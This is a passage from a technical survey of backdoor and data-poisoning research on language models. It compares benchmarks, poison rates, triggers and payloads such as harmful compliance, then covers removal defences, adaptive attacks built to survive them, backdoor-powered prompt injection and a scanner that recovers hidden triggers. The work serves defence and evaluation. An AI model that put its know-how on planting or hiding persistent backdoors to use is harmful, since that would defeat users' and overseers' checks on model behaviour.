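BackdoorLLM covers six "model architectures": GPT-2, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Most of its data-poisoning experiments use models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It tests the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with three data-poisoning attacks and one payload, compliance with harmful requests. These attacks succeeded 81% to 86% of the time.

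The poison rates are high. Half the training examples for the harmful-compliance backdoor in Llama-2-7B were poisoned, with 400 triggered harmful requests paired with harmful answers and 400 untriggered ones paired with safe answers. A rate this high is realistic mainly for an attacker who controls the training run.

Averaged over the five attacks, the fixed refusal appeared on 82% to 90% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, and harmful compliance appeared on 84% to 90%. Slanted opinions were harder to plant, appearing on 33% to 57%. The date trigger produced slanted opinions at most 13% of the time, but it produced the fixed refusal 93% of the time on Llama-2-13B.

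The benchmark reports attack success with and without the trigger, for the poisoned model and for the original one. A reader can therefore work out the interaction, the part of the effect that needs both the poison and the trigger. With the nonsense word, harmful compliance reached 90.9% on Llama-2-13B and 89.8% on Mistral-7B. The interaction was about 77 percentage points on Llama and only 33 on Mistral, because the original Mistral model already complied with more than 83% of the harmful requests. (The original model had no extra fine-tuning, so it is an imperfect baseline.)

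Li, Liu and colleagues had the same problem when they used the benchmark's harmful-compliance data for their survey of fine-tuning security. Their Llama-3.2-3B model refused at most 2% of the test requests before they added the backdoor, so the 95% attack success they measured afterwards is very weak evidence that the backdoor worked. On Qwen3-4B, refusals fell from at least 98% to about 10%, which is a real effect.

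*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, which follows BackdoorLLM's method, measures harmful compliance by counting any response without a refusal keyword as a success, so gibberish counts too. It uses 99 test prompts. BackdoorLLM's paper describes 120, but all five of its Llama-2-7B scores are whole multiples of 1/99, which suggests it also used 99. With that many prompts, a rate of 85% is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the five attacks, which scored between 82% and 88%, can't be ranked.

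ELBA-Bench adds a "false trigger rate", the share of inputs with a wrong trigger that still produce the payload (one minus near-trigger accuracy). On a dataset of tweets, an attack meant to require a combination of trigger words had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on Llama-2-7B, but its false trigger rate was 99%. Another attack, with a trigger found by optimisation, had a lower ASR of 88% but a false trigger rate of only 9%.

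In ELBA-Bench, four of the seven fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2-13B reached an ASR of 100% on a spam dataset, with clean accuracy between 50% and 58%. If half the test messages are spam, a model that gives every message the attacker's label would have an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 50%. These four attacks may therefore have produced broken classifiers rather than backdoored ones. The benchmark's main conclusions are that fine-tuning attacks beat prompt-only attacks on classification and that longer triggers work better when the model has to write text. The first conclusion would be more reliable if such cases were excluded.

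Fu and colleagues subtract a baseline. If $f$ is the share of responses that mention the chosen entity, their scores are

$$\text{attack success} = f_{\text{trigger}}-f_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{stealthiness} = 1-|f_{\text{no trigger}}-f_{\text{clean}}|,$$

where $f_{\text{clean}}$ comes from a model trained in the same way on unpoisoned data. Averaged over four entities, attack success ranged from 0.7 points on Yi-1.5-9B to 82 on Qwen-1.5-14B. That looks like a large difference in how vulnerable the models are, but all 22 were tested with one trigger, a short everyday question. When the researchers tried seven other triggers on Llama-3-8B with the car company as the payload, attack success went from 5.6 points to as much as 96.6. Out-of-place phrases worked best. Qwen-1.5-14B was the more vulnerable of the two models with six of the eight triggers, so the ranking isn't arbitrary, but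 a low score in the main table doesn't show that a model resists poisoning.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate $r$ from 0.01% to 5%. For the car company on Llama-3-8B, they fitted

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r-7.41.$$

According to the paper's equation, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the share of responses with a mention by about 4.2. A poison rate of 0.1% would therefore raise that share from about 0.06% to 0.07%, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially.

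PoisonForge varies the payload more systematically than the other three, which reveals effects that a benchmark with a single payload would miss. Across 12 models, the average ASR on the poem task was 38.8%, but 11 of them exceeded 70% with their most effective setting. Mentioning the entity five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the ASR. Lengthening the target output from 100 to 1,000 words reduced the ASR from 34% to 11%.

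### Defences

Only BackdoorLLM includes defences, and it tests them only on Llama-2-7B, against the five data-poisoning attacks and two payloads. One of the seven has GPT-4 read each prompt and judge whether it contains a trigger, which worked poorly. The others are:

- fine-tuning on 100 clean examples
- storing the weights at 4-bit precision
- pruning (removing) half the weights
- changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens
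- CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes
- CROW, which fine-tunes the model to keep its layers consistent with one another when its input is slightly disturbed

*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tried four of these on an ordinary harmful-compliance backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the ASR after each defence.

| Defence | Fixed refusal, Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance, Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance, Llama-3.1-8B |
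|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% | 95.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% | – |
| 4-bit weights | 81.5% | 83.0% | 97.1% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% | 74.0% |
| Temperature | 18.1% | 83.6% | 88.5% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% | – |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% | 7.2% |

The undefended 84.2% comes from BackdoorLLM's table of attacks. Its table of defences gives 96.1%, but that column repeats the figures for a different payload (wrong sentiment labels), apparently by mistake. Against a baseline of 96.1%, every defence seems to lower the ASR by at least 10 points, while against 84.2%, only CleanGen lowers it by more than 2. The paper's text supports the lower figure because it reports that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes raised the ASR, which the defence table as printed never shows.

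According to BackdoorLLM, results differ between the payloads because a fixed refusal is one repeated output, which is easy to overwrite, while harmful answers are all different. The newer results support this explanation for 4-bit weights and temperature, and mostly for pruning. They contradict it for CROW, which cut harmful compliance to 7.2%. Zeng and colleagues also found CROW effective against dirty-label attacks on recent models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, where it left an ASR of 6% to 18%, but it left 63% to 94% against clean-label attacks. BackdoorLLM's poisoning attacks all change the response, so the benchmark could not have revealed that weakness. It is unclear why CROW failed on Llama-2-7B, since the studies differ in model, training data and settings.

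The temperature result probably overstates how well the defence works. The researchers searched temperatures from 0 to 3 and chose 3 when the payload was a fixed refusal and 0.5 when it was harmful compliance. A defender who doesn't know the payload couldn't make that choice. At a temperature of 3, models tend to write near-nonsense, which doesn't contain the fixed refusal. The benchmark measures damage by perplexity, but its perplexities are the same with and without this defence, so they seem to describe the model's weights and not the text a user would get.

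### Common ground and gaps

All four benchmarks focus on open-weight models and on poison added after pretraining. They mostly use the same few datasets, and every attack has a trigger that fits into a single prompt. BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench plant their data-poisoning backdoors only through adapters, and PoisonForge mostly does the same. This choice can affect the results a lot. In PoisonForge, the average ASR was 43.1% with adapters and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to a diluted signal, but they used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, which could account for some of it. Li, Liu and colleagues found the opposite in small agents of 1 to 4 billion parameters, where adapters failed to plant a backdoor but full fine-tuning succeeded.

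None of the benchmarks poisons pretraining data. ELBA-Bench leaves this out because attackers rarely have access to it, although Souly and colleagues later planted backdoors with 250 poisoned documents. None includes an adaptive attacker, a defence applied to a clean model, or a detector that has to tell backdoored models from clean ones. They also omit triggers spread over several turns of conversation and agents that use tools. The largest model backdoored in any of the benchmarks has 70 billion parameters.

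### What a shared benchmark gains and costs

Shared code and data save researchers much work. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* took its attacks from BackdoorLLM, and Li, Liu and colleagues took training data from BackdoorLLM. Running a benchmark can also take little compute. PoisonForge's roughly 550 training runs took about 275 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

A standard benchmark also makes results comparable, but only within that benchmark. BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench both run the nonsense-word attack on Llama-2-7B with harmful requests from AdvBench, but BackdoorLLM reports an ASR of 87.9% and ELBA-Bench reports 44.0%. For the topic-phrase attack, the figures are 81.8% and 14.8%. Attacks with the same name can differ in poison rate, trigger or scoring, so a researcher who compares a new attack with a published score should rerun the old one.

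A copying error spreads more easily when many people reuse the table it appears in. In ELBA-Bench's question-answering results, all 12 scores for Vicuna-13B are identical to those for Vicuna-33B. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the Vicuna-33B scores can't be treated as independent evidence.

A defence can do well on a fixed set of attacks without working as well on others. It could do well on all five of BackdoorLLM's poisoning attacks by handling three triggers, and CROW's results on clean-label attacks show how much a change in the poisoned data can matter. The models used in tests also become outdated. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* used Llama 2, released in 2023, for all its main experiments in 2026 because earlier work on backdoors had used it. This makes the results easier to compare with those of older papers but less informative about current models.

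### Findings that later work has checked

BackdoorLLM found that weight editing works much less well on larger models. BadEdit, a weight-editing attack, changed the sentiment label on more than 98% of triggered reviews with GPT-2, but on only 61% to 71% with Llama-3-8B. With Llama-3-8B, 48% of reviews received the attacker's label even without the trigger. The paper attributes the weaker results to larger models having more redundant parameters, which makes it harder to find the right ones to edit.

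Li, Liu and colleagues confirmed that the attack is weak on newer models, but model size is a poor explanation for their results. On Llama-3.2-1B, which is smaller than the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, BadEdit succeeded on only 21% of reviews and never made the model assign a news article the attacker's topic. They used a stricter measure, which counts only inputs that the model had classified correctly and that did not already have the attacker's label. The stricter measure can't explain the gap from GPT-2, whose success rate would be close to 100% on either measure. Something about how developers build or train newer models seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

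Results are mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. They were more vulnerable in some of PoisonBench's model families and less vulnerable in others, and PoisonForge found no significant relationship. Reese and colleagues summarise BackdoorLLM as indicating that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors, but that pattern in the benchmark comes from BadChain, an attack that doesn't alter the model.

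*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted PoisonBench's training procedure, poisoning 10% of the preference pairs so that the topic of AI would trigger the payload, hostility to AI. The attack worked on both models tested, but the models learned to prefer the poisoned responses in training more reliably than they produced the payload on new prompts. A tester who checks only which of two responses a model prefers would therefore overestimate how well the attack works.

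Li, Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce an attack that appears in both BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench and got the opposite of the intended effect. They poisoned 1% of a training set to make small models negative about a politician, but none of the responses about the politician were negative, and about 70% were positive. They suggest that the newer model they used to write the poisoned examples may have given the examples a different tone, or that the newer judge may have scored tone differently.

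## Which attacks have been tested against which defences

The benchmarks pair only a few attacks with a few defences, and most papers that introduce a defence test it about as narrowly. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that most used between one and five attacks. The two most popular attacks date from 2017, and none of the five most popular is newer than 2021. Most attacks were dirty-label and had visible triggers. Only 9 papers reported how stealthy the attack was, meaning how hard it was to notice in the inputs, the activations or the weights.

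Most of these papers are about images. Text has received more attention since 2022, but researchers who test a defence on images rarely test it on text. The counts are therefore better evidence about backdoor research in general than about work on language models.

About 58% of the papers in the survey considered an adaptive attacker (about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). This contradicts the survey's introduction, which says that researchers "almost never" test defences against such attackers. The count doesn't measure how strong the attackers were, so some of the tests may have been weak.

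How well a defence works can depend on the attack. In the survey's own experiments on a dataset with 100 kinds of image, two defences cut the ASR of simple triggers to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Against a clean-label attack, the defences with the lowest ASR left clean accuracy below 10%. The best compromise was an ASR of about 22% with clean accuracy of about 53%.

### How the main defences work

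The simplest removal defence is plain retraining, in which the defender continues to train the suspect model on clean examples to try to overwrite the backdoor. But these examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't directly teach the model to stop producing the payload when the trigger appears.

In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues took models backdoored to obey harmful requests after a long literary quotation and retrained each one on 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 6% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct but rose from 82% to 88% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After retraining, the version of the Llama model without safety training obeyed every harmful request, with or without the trigger.

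BEEAR makes use of a regularity inside backdoored models: triggers tend to shift a model's internal activations in a consistent direction. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so BEEAR searches for the shift instead. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $\delta$ a vector added to the activations at one chosen layer, the same for every prompt. In simplified form, BEEAR solves

$$\delta^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\delta} L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta,\delta), \qquad \min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta,\delta^*(\theta)\big)+L_{\text{useful}}(\theta).$$

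The defence finds the vector that most easily makes the model behave harmfully when added to its activations. It then changes the parameters so that the model behaves safely even with that vector added, while training on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful. If the real trigger shifts the activations in a similar direction, that trigger should stop working too.

BEEAR needs examples of harmful and safe behaviour, so the defender has to guess something about the payload. In Li and colleagues' tests, each model wrote its own examples of safe refusals. BEEAR cut ASR from 52% to 0% on Qwen3-4B but only from 88% to 55% on Llama-3.2-3B, and it barely helped on the 1-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers suggest that a model that doesn't refuse reliably can't supply good examples.

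Activations change fairly steadily from one layer to the next on clean inputs, but a trigger makes these changes fluctuate. CROW's consistency training teaches the model to keep them steady, which should weaken the trigger's effect without the defender having to guess the trigger.

A more indirect method is to plant a second backdoor and then remove it. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the defender trains the model to respond to a known trigger, then trains it to behave normally when that trigger appears. This is meant to work because both backdoors may depend on the same internal mechanism. To check this, the researchers compared the directions of the average activation changes caused by each trigger. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types (1 means the same direction). Some of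 this similarity may come from similar outputs, because both backdoors made the model obey harmful requests. The defence assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do.

Pruning removes the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* searches for tokens that act like a trigger, then removes the neurons most closely tied to their effect. On six open-weight models, removing 0.1% of neurons cut ASR by more than 95% in relative terms, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. The search may not have to find the attacker's exact trigger, because other words could also activate the tested backdoors.

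RepGuard tries to separate the features that carry a backdoor from those the model needs for normal work. DeCE, designed for models that write code, changes the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. A defender can use DeCE only during training, so someone who downloads a finished model would have to retrain it.

CleanGen is a runtime defence. While the suspect model writes, CleanGen compares the probability it gives each token with the probability from a second, trusted model:

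$$\text{suspicion}(w)=\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(w)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(w)}.$$

CleanGen replaces a token with one from a trusted model when the suspect model gives it a much higher probability than the trusted model does. For example, it replaces a token if the suspect model gives it a probability of 90% and the trusted model gives it 0.1%, a ratio of 900. This requires running both models, and the trusted one must not contain the same backdoor.

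*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* tested CleanGen and CROW on backdoors that make a model praise or disparage a topic. Particular words triggered some of the backdoors, and the topic itself triggered others. Both defences could weaken the backdoors, but only by either substantially reducing the model's general performance or using a lot of extra computation.

### Dirty-label and clean-label attacks

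Zeng and colleagues tested four of these defences on a wider set of attacks. They backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on datasets of news topics, film reviews and harmful requests. The triggers were a rare word, a phrase or a style, each used in a dirty-label and a clean-label attack. They tried all four defences on each of the 54 combinations of model, dataset and attack. The table gives the average ASR after each defence.

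| Defence | Llama, dirty-label | Llama, clean-label | Gemma, dirty-label | Gemma, clean-label | Qwen, dirty-label | Qwen, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17% | 90% | 14% | 88% | 11% | 86% |
| CROW | 16% | 91% | 13% | 89% | 10% | 86% |
| RepGuard | 92% | 31% | 90% | 27% | 87% | 22% |
| DeCE | 60% | 63% | 56% | 61% | 52% | 58% |

Like CROW, BEEAR is weak against clean-label attacks, while RepGuard is weak against dirty-label attacks. DeCE is mediocre against both, and the pattern holds on all three models. A defender who downloads a model doesn't know how the attacker labelled the poisoned examples, and so can't choose the right defence. An obvious next test would be to apply CROW and RepGuard one after the other, since each handles the attacks that the other misses.

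The comparison reports only ASR, so it doesn't show how much each defence reduced clean accuracy. It also gives identical undefended rates for all three models, apparently because of a copying mistake. This hardly matters for the news and review datasets, because other results in the paper show that every attack there had an undefended ASR above 91%. It matters more for harmful requests. Elsewhere in the paper, two of the dirty-label backdoors on Llama have an undefended ASR of 61% and 65%, but after RepGuard the figures are 80% and 84%. Either RepGuard made these backdoors stronger or the two sets of results come from different training runs.

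### An explanation from internal features

Zeng and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the model encodes the two kinds of backdoor. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each backdoored model, they selected the features that contributed most to the shift towards the attacker's label and measured how active each was in the clean and poisoned models, with and without the trigger.

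An *interaction* feature becomes active only when the poisoned model receives the trigger. One such feature in Gemma had an average activation of 14.1 in that condition and 0.5 or less in the others. A *mixed* feature is active in all conditions but more active when the poisoned model receives the trigger. One had an average activation of 52.9 in that condition and between 26 and 29 in the others. *Suppressed* features are active in normal use and switch off when the backdoor activates. *Weight-modified* features are more active in the poisoned model whether or not the trigger is present.

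Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label cases and made up 47% of the top features overall. Mixed features were the largest group in all 27 clean-label cases, at 46%, while interaction features made up 21%. According to the researchers, BEEAR and CROW look for a distinct disturbance caused by the trigger, which interaction features produce. Clean-label backdoors share more features with the model's normal processing, so the disturbance is harder to isolate. RepGuard and DeCE reshape features more broadly, which suits shared features but doesn't target the sharp interaction features.

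The counts are good evidence that the two kinds of backdoor differ inside the model, although part of the difference may be one of degree. A feature counts as an interaction feature only if it is at least twice as active, after a small margin, when the poisoned model is given the trigger as in any other condition. Features that fit none of the other definitions go into the mixed group. The mixed feature described above would have counted as an interaction feature if the threshold had been 1.6 times instead of twice.

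The researchers also tested whether they could stop the backdoor by replacing the activations of suspicious features with values from a reference model while the poisoned model ran. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the attack success rate fell to 15.4% or less in all 54 cases. With the original model as the reference, it fell to 28.2% or less, and clean accuracy was at most 4.1 points below that of a model without a backdoor. So some of the replaced features help produce the payload in both clean-label and dirty-label attacks.

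This experiment doesn't show why BEEAR and CROW fail, because the researchers chose which features to replace by how far their activations departed from those on clean inputs, regardless of which of the four groups the features belonged to. The explanation linking features to failed defences is still an inference from what each defence was designed to do. A more direct test would apply BEEAR or CROW to both kinds of backdoored model and measure which features change. If the explanation is right, the interaction features should weaken and the mixed ones should remain.

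Feature replacement may also work less well in practice than it did in these tests. The researchers report the lowest ASR they could reach with little loss of clean accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure ASR to find the setting that achieves it. The method also averages activations over the inputs to be protected. If only one input in a thousand contains the trigger, the average will barely change, and the relevant features may not stand out.

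*LLM Forensics* gives another reason for caution, because it found that a feature can reliably detect a trigger without controlling the payload. The researchers trained two kinds of sparse autoencoder on the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, which has a trigger for French as well as one for German. Both kinds had features that perfectly separated prompts with the French trigger from other text. Switching off these features reduced the rate of French output by up to 79 percentage points with one kind, but by at most 6 points with the other. Zeng and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they counted features that contribute to the attacker's label, but they chose which features to replace by activity alone.

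Some results don't fit a simple division between clean-label and dirty-label attacks. In BackdoorLLM, CROW failed to stop harmful compliance on Llama-2-7B, although the attack was dirty-label. BEEAR's results on the small Llama models are another exception. The type of attack, the model and its safety training all seem to matter a lot.

### Attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning

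Li and colleagues also tested defences against attacks from other stages of fine-tuning, using models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In two of their five experiments, they tried to repair models that obeyed harmful requests after the literary quotation. Antidote scores each parameter by its importance to harmful outputs and removes the highest-scoring ones. Safe LoRA compares a model's weights before and after safety training to find a "safe" direction, then projects the adapter layers that deviate most from that direction onto it. The table gives the ASR before and after each defence.

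| Model | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

Antidote helped on only one model. On Llama-3.2-3B it also raised the rate of harmful compliance without the trigger from 4% to 88%. Safe LoRA did less damage, but most of its gains were small. The tests used 50 prompts, so the drops on the two 3-billion-parameter Llama models amount to five or six prompts each. The 1-billion-parameter model complied with at least 96% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so we can learn almost nothing about backdoors from its results.

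The ASR without any defence also varies a lot between experiments. For the same attack on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it was 56% in the retraining test, 21% in the BEEAR test, and 4% and 8% here. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it ranged from 2% to 84%. With this much variation, one before-and-after comparison isn't enough to rank the defences.

In another experiment, the researchers tested Safe LoRA against a malicious adapter that a user merges with a harmless one. The attack success rate fell by at most about 4 percentage points. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model on which the attack had a clear effect, it stayed between 87% and 91%. The malicious adapter changes only the feed-forward parts of the network. The researchers think the safe direction onto which Safe LoRA projects an adapter mostly reflects changes in the attention parts, which would explain why the projection fails to remove the backdoor.

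They also tested BEAT, a runtime defence that adds a harmful request to each input and checks how much the model's response to that request changes, since a trigger should make the model more willing to comply. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. BEAT's developers reported an average AUROC of 99.6% on safety-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In these tests the highest was 74%, and BEAT caught at most 2% of triggered inputs with its threshold set to flag 5% of clean ones.

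BEAT's AUROC was 4% on Llama-3.2-3B. The scores separated triggered inputs from clean ones, but in the wrong direction, so reversing them would have given about 96%. A defender without known triggered inputs could not tell that the scores needed reversing.

In the remaining experiment, Li and colleagues applied each of three defences to each of three models, then attacked the nine resulting models with EmbedX, which plants a backdoor by altering the vectors that represent certain tokens. Each model had three triggers. The attack success rate was 100% for 24 of the 27 triggers and 98% for the other three.

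A backdoor's location in the model seems to predict a defence's failure better than the stage at which the attacker planted it. The researchers conclude that defences from one stage can't counter attacks from another. But EmbedX, Safe LoRA and Antidote all belong to the last of the researchers' three stages, and in the other experiments both defences still mostly failed against EmbedX. Safe LoRA eliminated the backdoor in one of six tests and left an attack success rate of at least 99.8% in three. Antidote had almost no effect in any of the six tests on Llama models. EmbedX hides its triggers in the token vectors, and both defences change other weights.

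### A matrix of published tests

The next table covers eight papers from October 2025 to November 2026 that test removal or runtime methods on backdoored generative models. Besides the papers already discussed in this section, it includes *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* and *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). "Tested" means that at least two of the eight papers contain such a test, "once" means that one does, and "not found" means that none does. The papers are a convenience sample, so tests marked "not found" may exist in other papers.

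For the dummy-backdoor, neuron-pruning and persistent-backdoor papers, the table includes only the defence or attack each paper introduces, not older ones tested for comparison. "Before or during training" includes strengthening a model before an attacker fine-tunes it. "Targeted retraining" covers methods such as BEEAR and CROW.

| Attack | Before or during training | Plain retraining | Targeted retraining | Pruning or other weight changes | Runtime |
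|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase trigger, dirty-label | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Style or sentence-structure trigger, dirty-label | Tested | Not found | Tested | Not found | Once |
| Topic trigger | Not found | Not found | Once | Not found | Once |
| Clean-label, any trigger | Once | Not found | Once | Not found | Once |
| Direct weight editing | Once | Not found | Not found | Once | Not found |
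| Altered token vectors | Once | Not found | Once | Once | Tested |
| Malicious adapter merged with another | Not found | Not found | Not found | Once | Not found |
| Poisoned pretraining data | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Once |
| Trigger spread over several turns, or agent using tools | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Of the 45 combinations of attack and defence, 24 do not appear in the sampled papers and 13 appear in only one. The tests are concentrated on dirty-label attacks with a word or phrase as the trigger, which BackdoorLLM also uses. The sampled papers test plain retraining, the defence that needs the fewest resources, only on such attacks. All the clean-label results come from Zeng and colleagues, so the striking contrast between RepGuard and CROW on those attacks still needs independent replication.

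A filled cell means only that the defence was tested, not that it worked or that the test was informative. The entry for strengthening a model before weight editing comes from Li and colleagues. One of their methods cut ASR on a news task from 40% to 9.5%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 32% to 13%. Guessing among the task's four possible answers would score about 25%, so the model was only slightly better than chance before the defence and worse than chance afterwards.

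The entry for poisoned pretraining data comes from *LLM Forensics*. The researchers already knew the trigger and used it to find the features they switched off, but a defender would have to find those features without knowing the trigger.

A defence may also work well against its intended threat but fail against a backdoor with a similar payload. Chen and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page. On a phishing task, one defence based on further training cut the success rate of five ordinary injection attacks to 0.4% or less on three models. When a backdoor made the model obey the hidden instructions, the attack still succeeded about 98% of the time despite the same defence. The defence wasn't designed to remove backdoors, so this result isn't evidence that it fails against ordinary injections. But a developer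 who tested only ordinary injections would wrongly conclude that the model was safe from hidden instructions.

### Adaptive attackers as a test condition

Researchers publish their defences, so attackers can read them. A test that uses only older attacks therefore measures how well a defence works against attackers who don't know about it. This is a useful first check, since a defence that fails against old attacks is unlikely to stop new ones, but it isn't enough to show that the defence will work once people rely on it.

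Small changes to an attack can make a defence much less effective. Li and colleagues cite a test by the developers of the EmbedX attack in which the defence BEEAR cut the attack success rate of a basic version from 100% to 44.5%. After the developers added constraints that made the backdoor less conspicuous inside the model, BEEAR cut the rate only to 82%.

*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* compares five older attacks with a new one designed to survive later defences. On Llama-3.1-8B, one defence cut an older attack's success rate from 97.1% to 14.4%. The new attack remained effective against all seven defences in the study. The new attack's developers needed to know only a weakness that earlier backdoors shared, not a defence's exact settings or training data, so keeping those details secret would have given little protection.

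The attacker in that study controls the whole training objective, so a defence that fails there may still stop an attacker who can only poison the data. An adaptive test is hard to interpret unless the researchers state what the attacker knows about the defence, what the attacker can change, and how many attempts the attacker gets.

The benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tests methods that look for backdoors instead of removing them, and it includes a backdoor built to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoors themselves.

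A successful adaptive attack proves that the defence can be beaten under the stated conditions. A failed one is weaker evidence that the defence works, because the researchers may not have tried hard enough, especially if they also designed the defence. A test by an independent team with a reason to break the defence is more convincing.

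## Testing tools that look for an unknown backdoor

Removing a backdoor usually lowers a model's accuracy somewhat, so an owner first wants to know whether the model has one. A detector checks for a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. It usually receives the model's files, and many detectors also need something to compare them with, such as the original model, clean fine-tuned models or ordinary prompts. Most detectors return a suspicion score, and the auditor flags any model that scores above a threshold.

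Researchers test a detector on both clean and backdoored models. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean models it flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a model tends to raise both rates. AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, here compares the scores of backdoored and clean models rather than those of triggered and clean inputs.

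Papers use the word "detection" for three different results:

- flagging a model, which means judging that it contains a backdoor
- recovering the trigger, or at least some input that activates the backdoor
- noticing activation, which means recognising, while the model is running, that the current prompt has activated the backdoor

Scores for flagging backdoored models are percentages of models, while scores for noticing when a backdoor activates are percentages of prompts, so 88% on one and 99% on the other are not comparable. A tool can also do one of these tasks without the others. A scanner can correctly flag a model without finding the attacker's trigger, and a monitor that notices activation is little help to an auditor who has no triggered prompt to try.

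### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that flags suspect models and tries to recover their triggers. It needs the model's files but no training data or clean model for comparison. It assumes the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, and it works in four steps.

The scanner first tries to make the model repeat its training data. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduced poisoned examples, including the trigger, and reproduced them more precisely than clean ones. For the main backdoor in the study, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family.

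Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, joins overlapping fragments, and takes the strings from the largest group.

It then cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$. Leaving out two corrections for empty and repetitive outputs, it ranks the candidates by

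$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p)+\delta H(x,p)+\zeta D(x,p)\big],$$

where a low value is suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. $A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, which is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. $H$ is the entropy of the output, meaning how unpredictable it is, and a trigger lowers it by forcing the model towards the payload. $D$ is based on the log-probability of the answer the model would normally give, which also falls when the trigger is present.

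Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 simple, unrelated questions. If the payload is a fixed phrase, a working trigger makes all the answers nearly identical. The scanner measures how similar the answers are to each other on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5.

The main test used 41 backdoored models that repeat a short hostile phrase when a fixed trigger appears. They ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged 36 of them (88%) and none of 13 clean models. Its top candidate for the trigger was exactly right for 25 of the 41 (61%). For nine others, it was part of the trigger, or the trigger with small changes or extra text. For the remaining two flagged models, it shared little more than the first character with the real trigger but still produced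 the hostile phrase every time.

Partial triggers can work because many backdoors have low near-trigger accuracy, meaning they also activate on text that only resembles the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker could train a model to activate the backdoor only on the exact trigger, which would make partial triggers useless.

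Identifying the trigger in the leaked text seems harder than getting the model to leak it. One family of six 1.5-billion-parameter models leaked the trigger in 80% of outputs on average, but the scanner detected only four of them. It detected all 12 Phi-4-mini models, which averaged 54%. In three of its five misses, the scanner ranked a piece of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, it lost the trigger while looking for recurring strings.

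All 41 models have the same trigger and payload. The researchers trained 39 of them, varying the original model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed, and downloaded two others that already contained this backdoor. The 88% therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one particular backdoor in different models. The scanner might do much better or worse on another backdoor.

The evidence on a less predictable payload is weaker. The researchers trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt names a particular year. The scanner flagged five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. For these models, it used different weights in the ranking formula and a different final test, which flags a model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of insecure programs. An auditor who doesn't know the payload wouldn't know which weights and test to use, even though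 the method is supposed to need no such knowledge.

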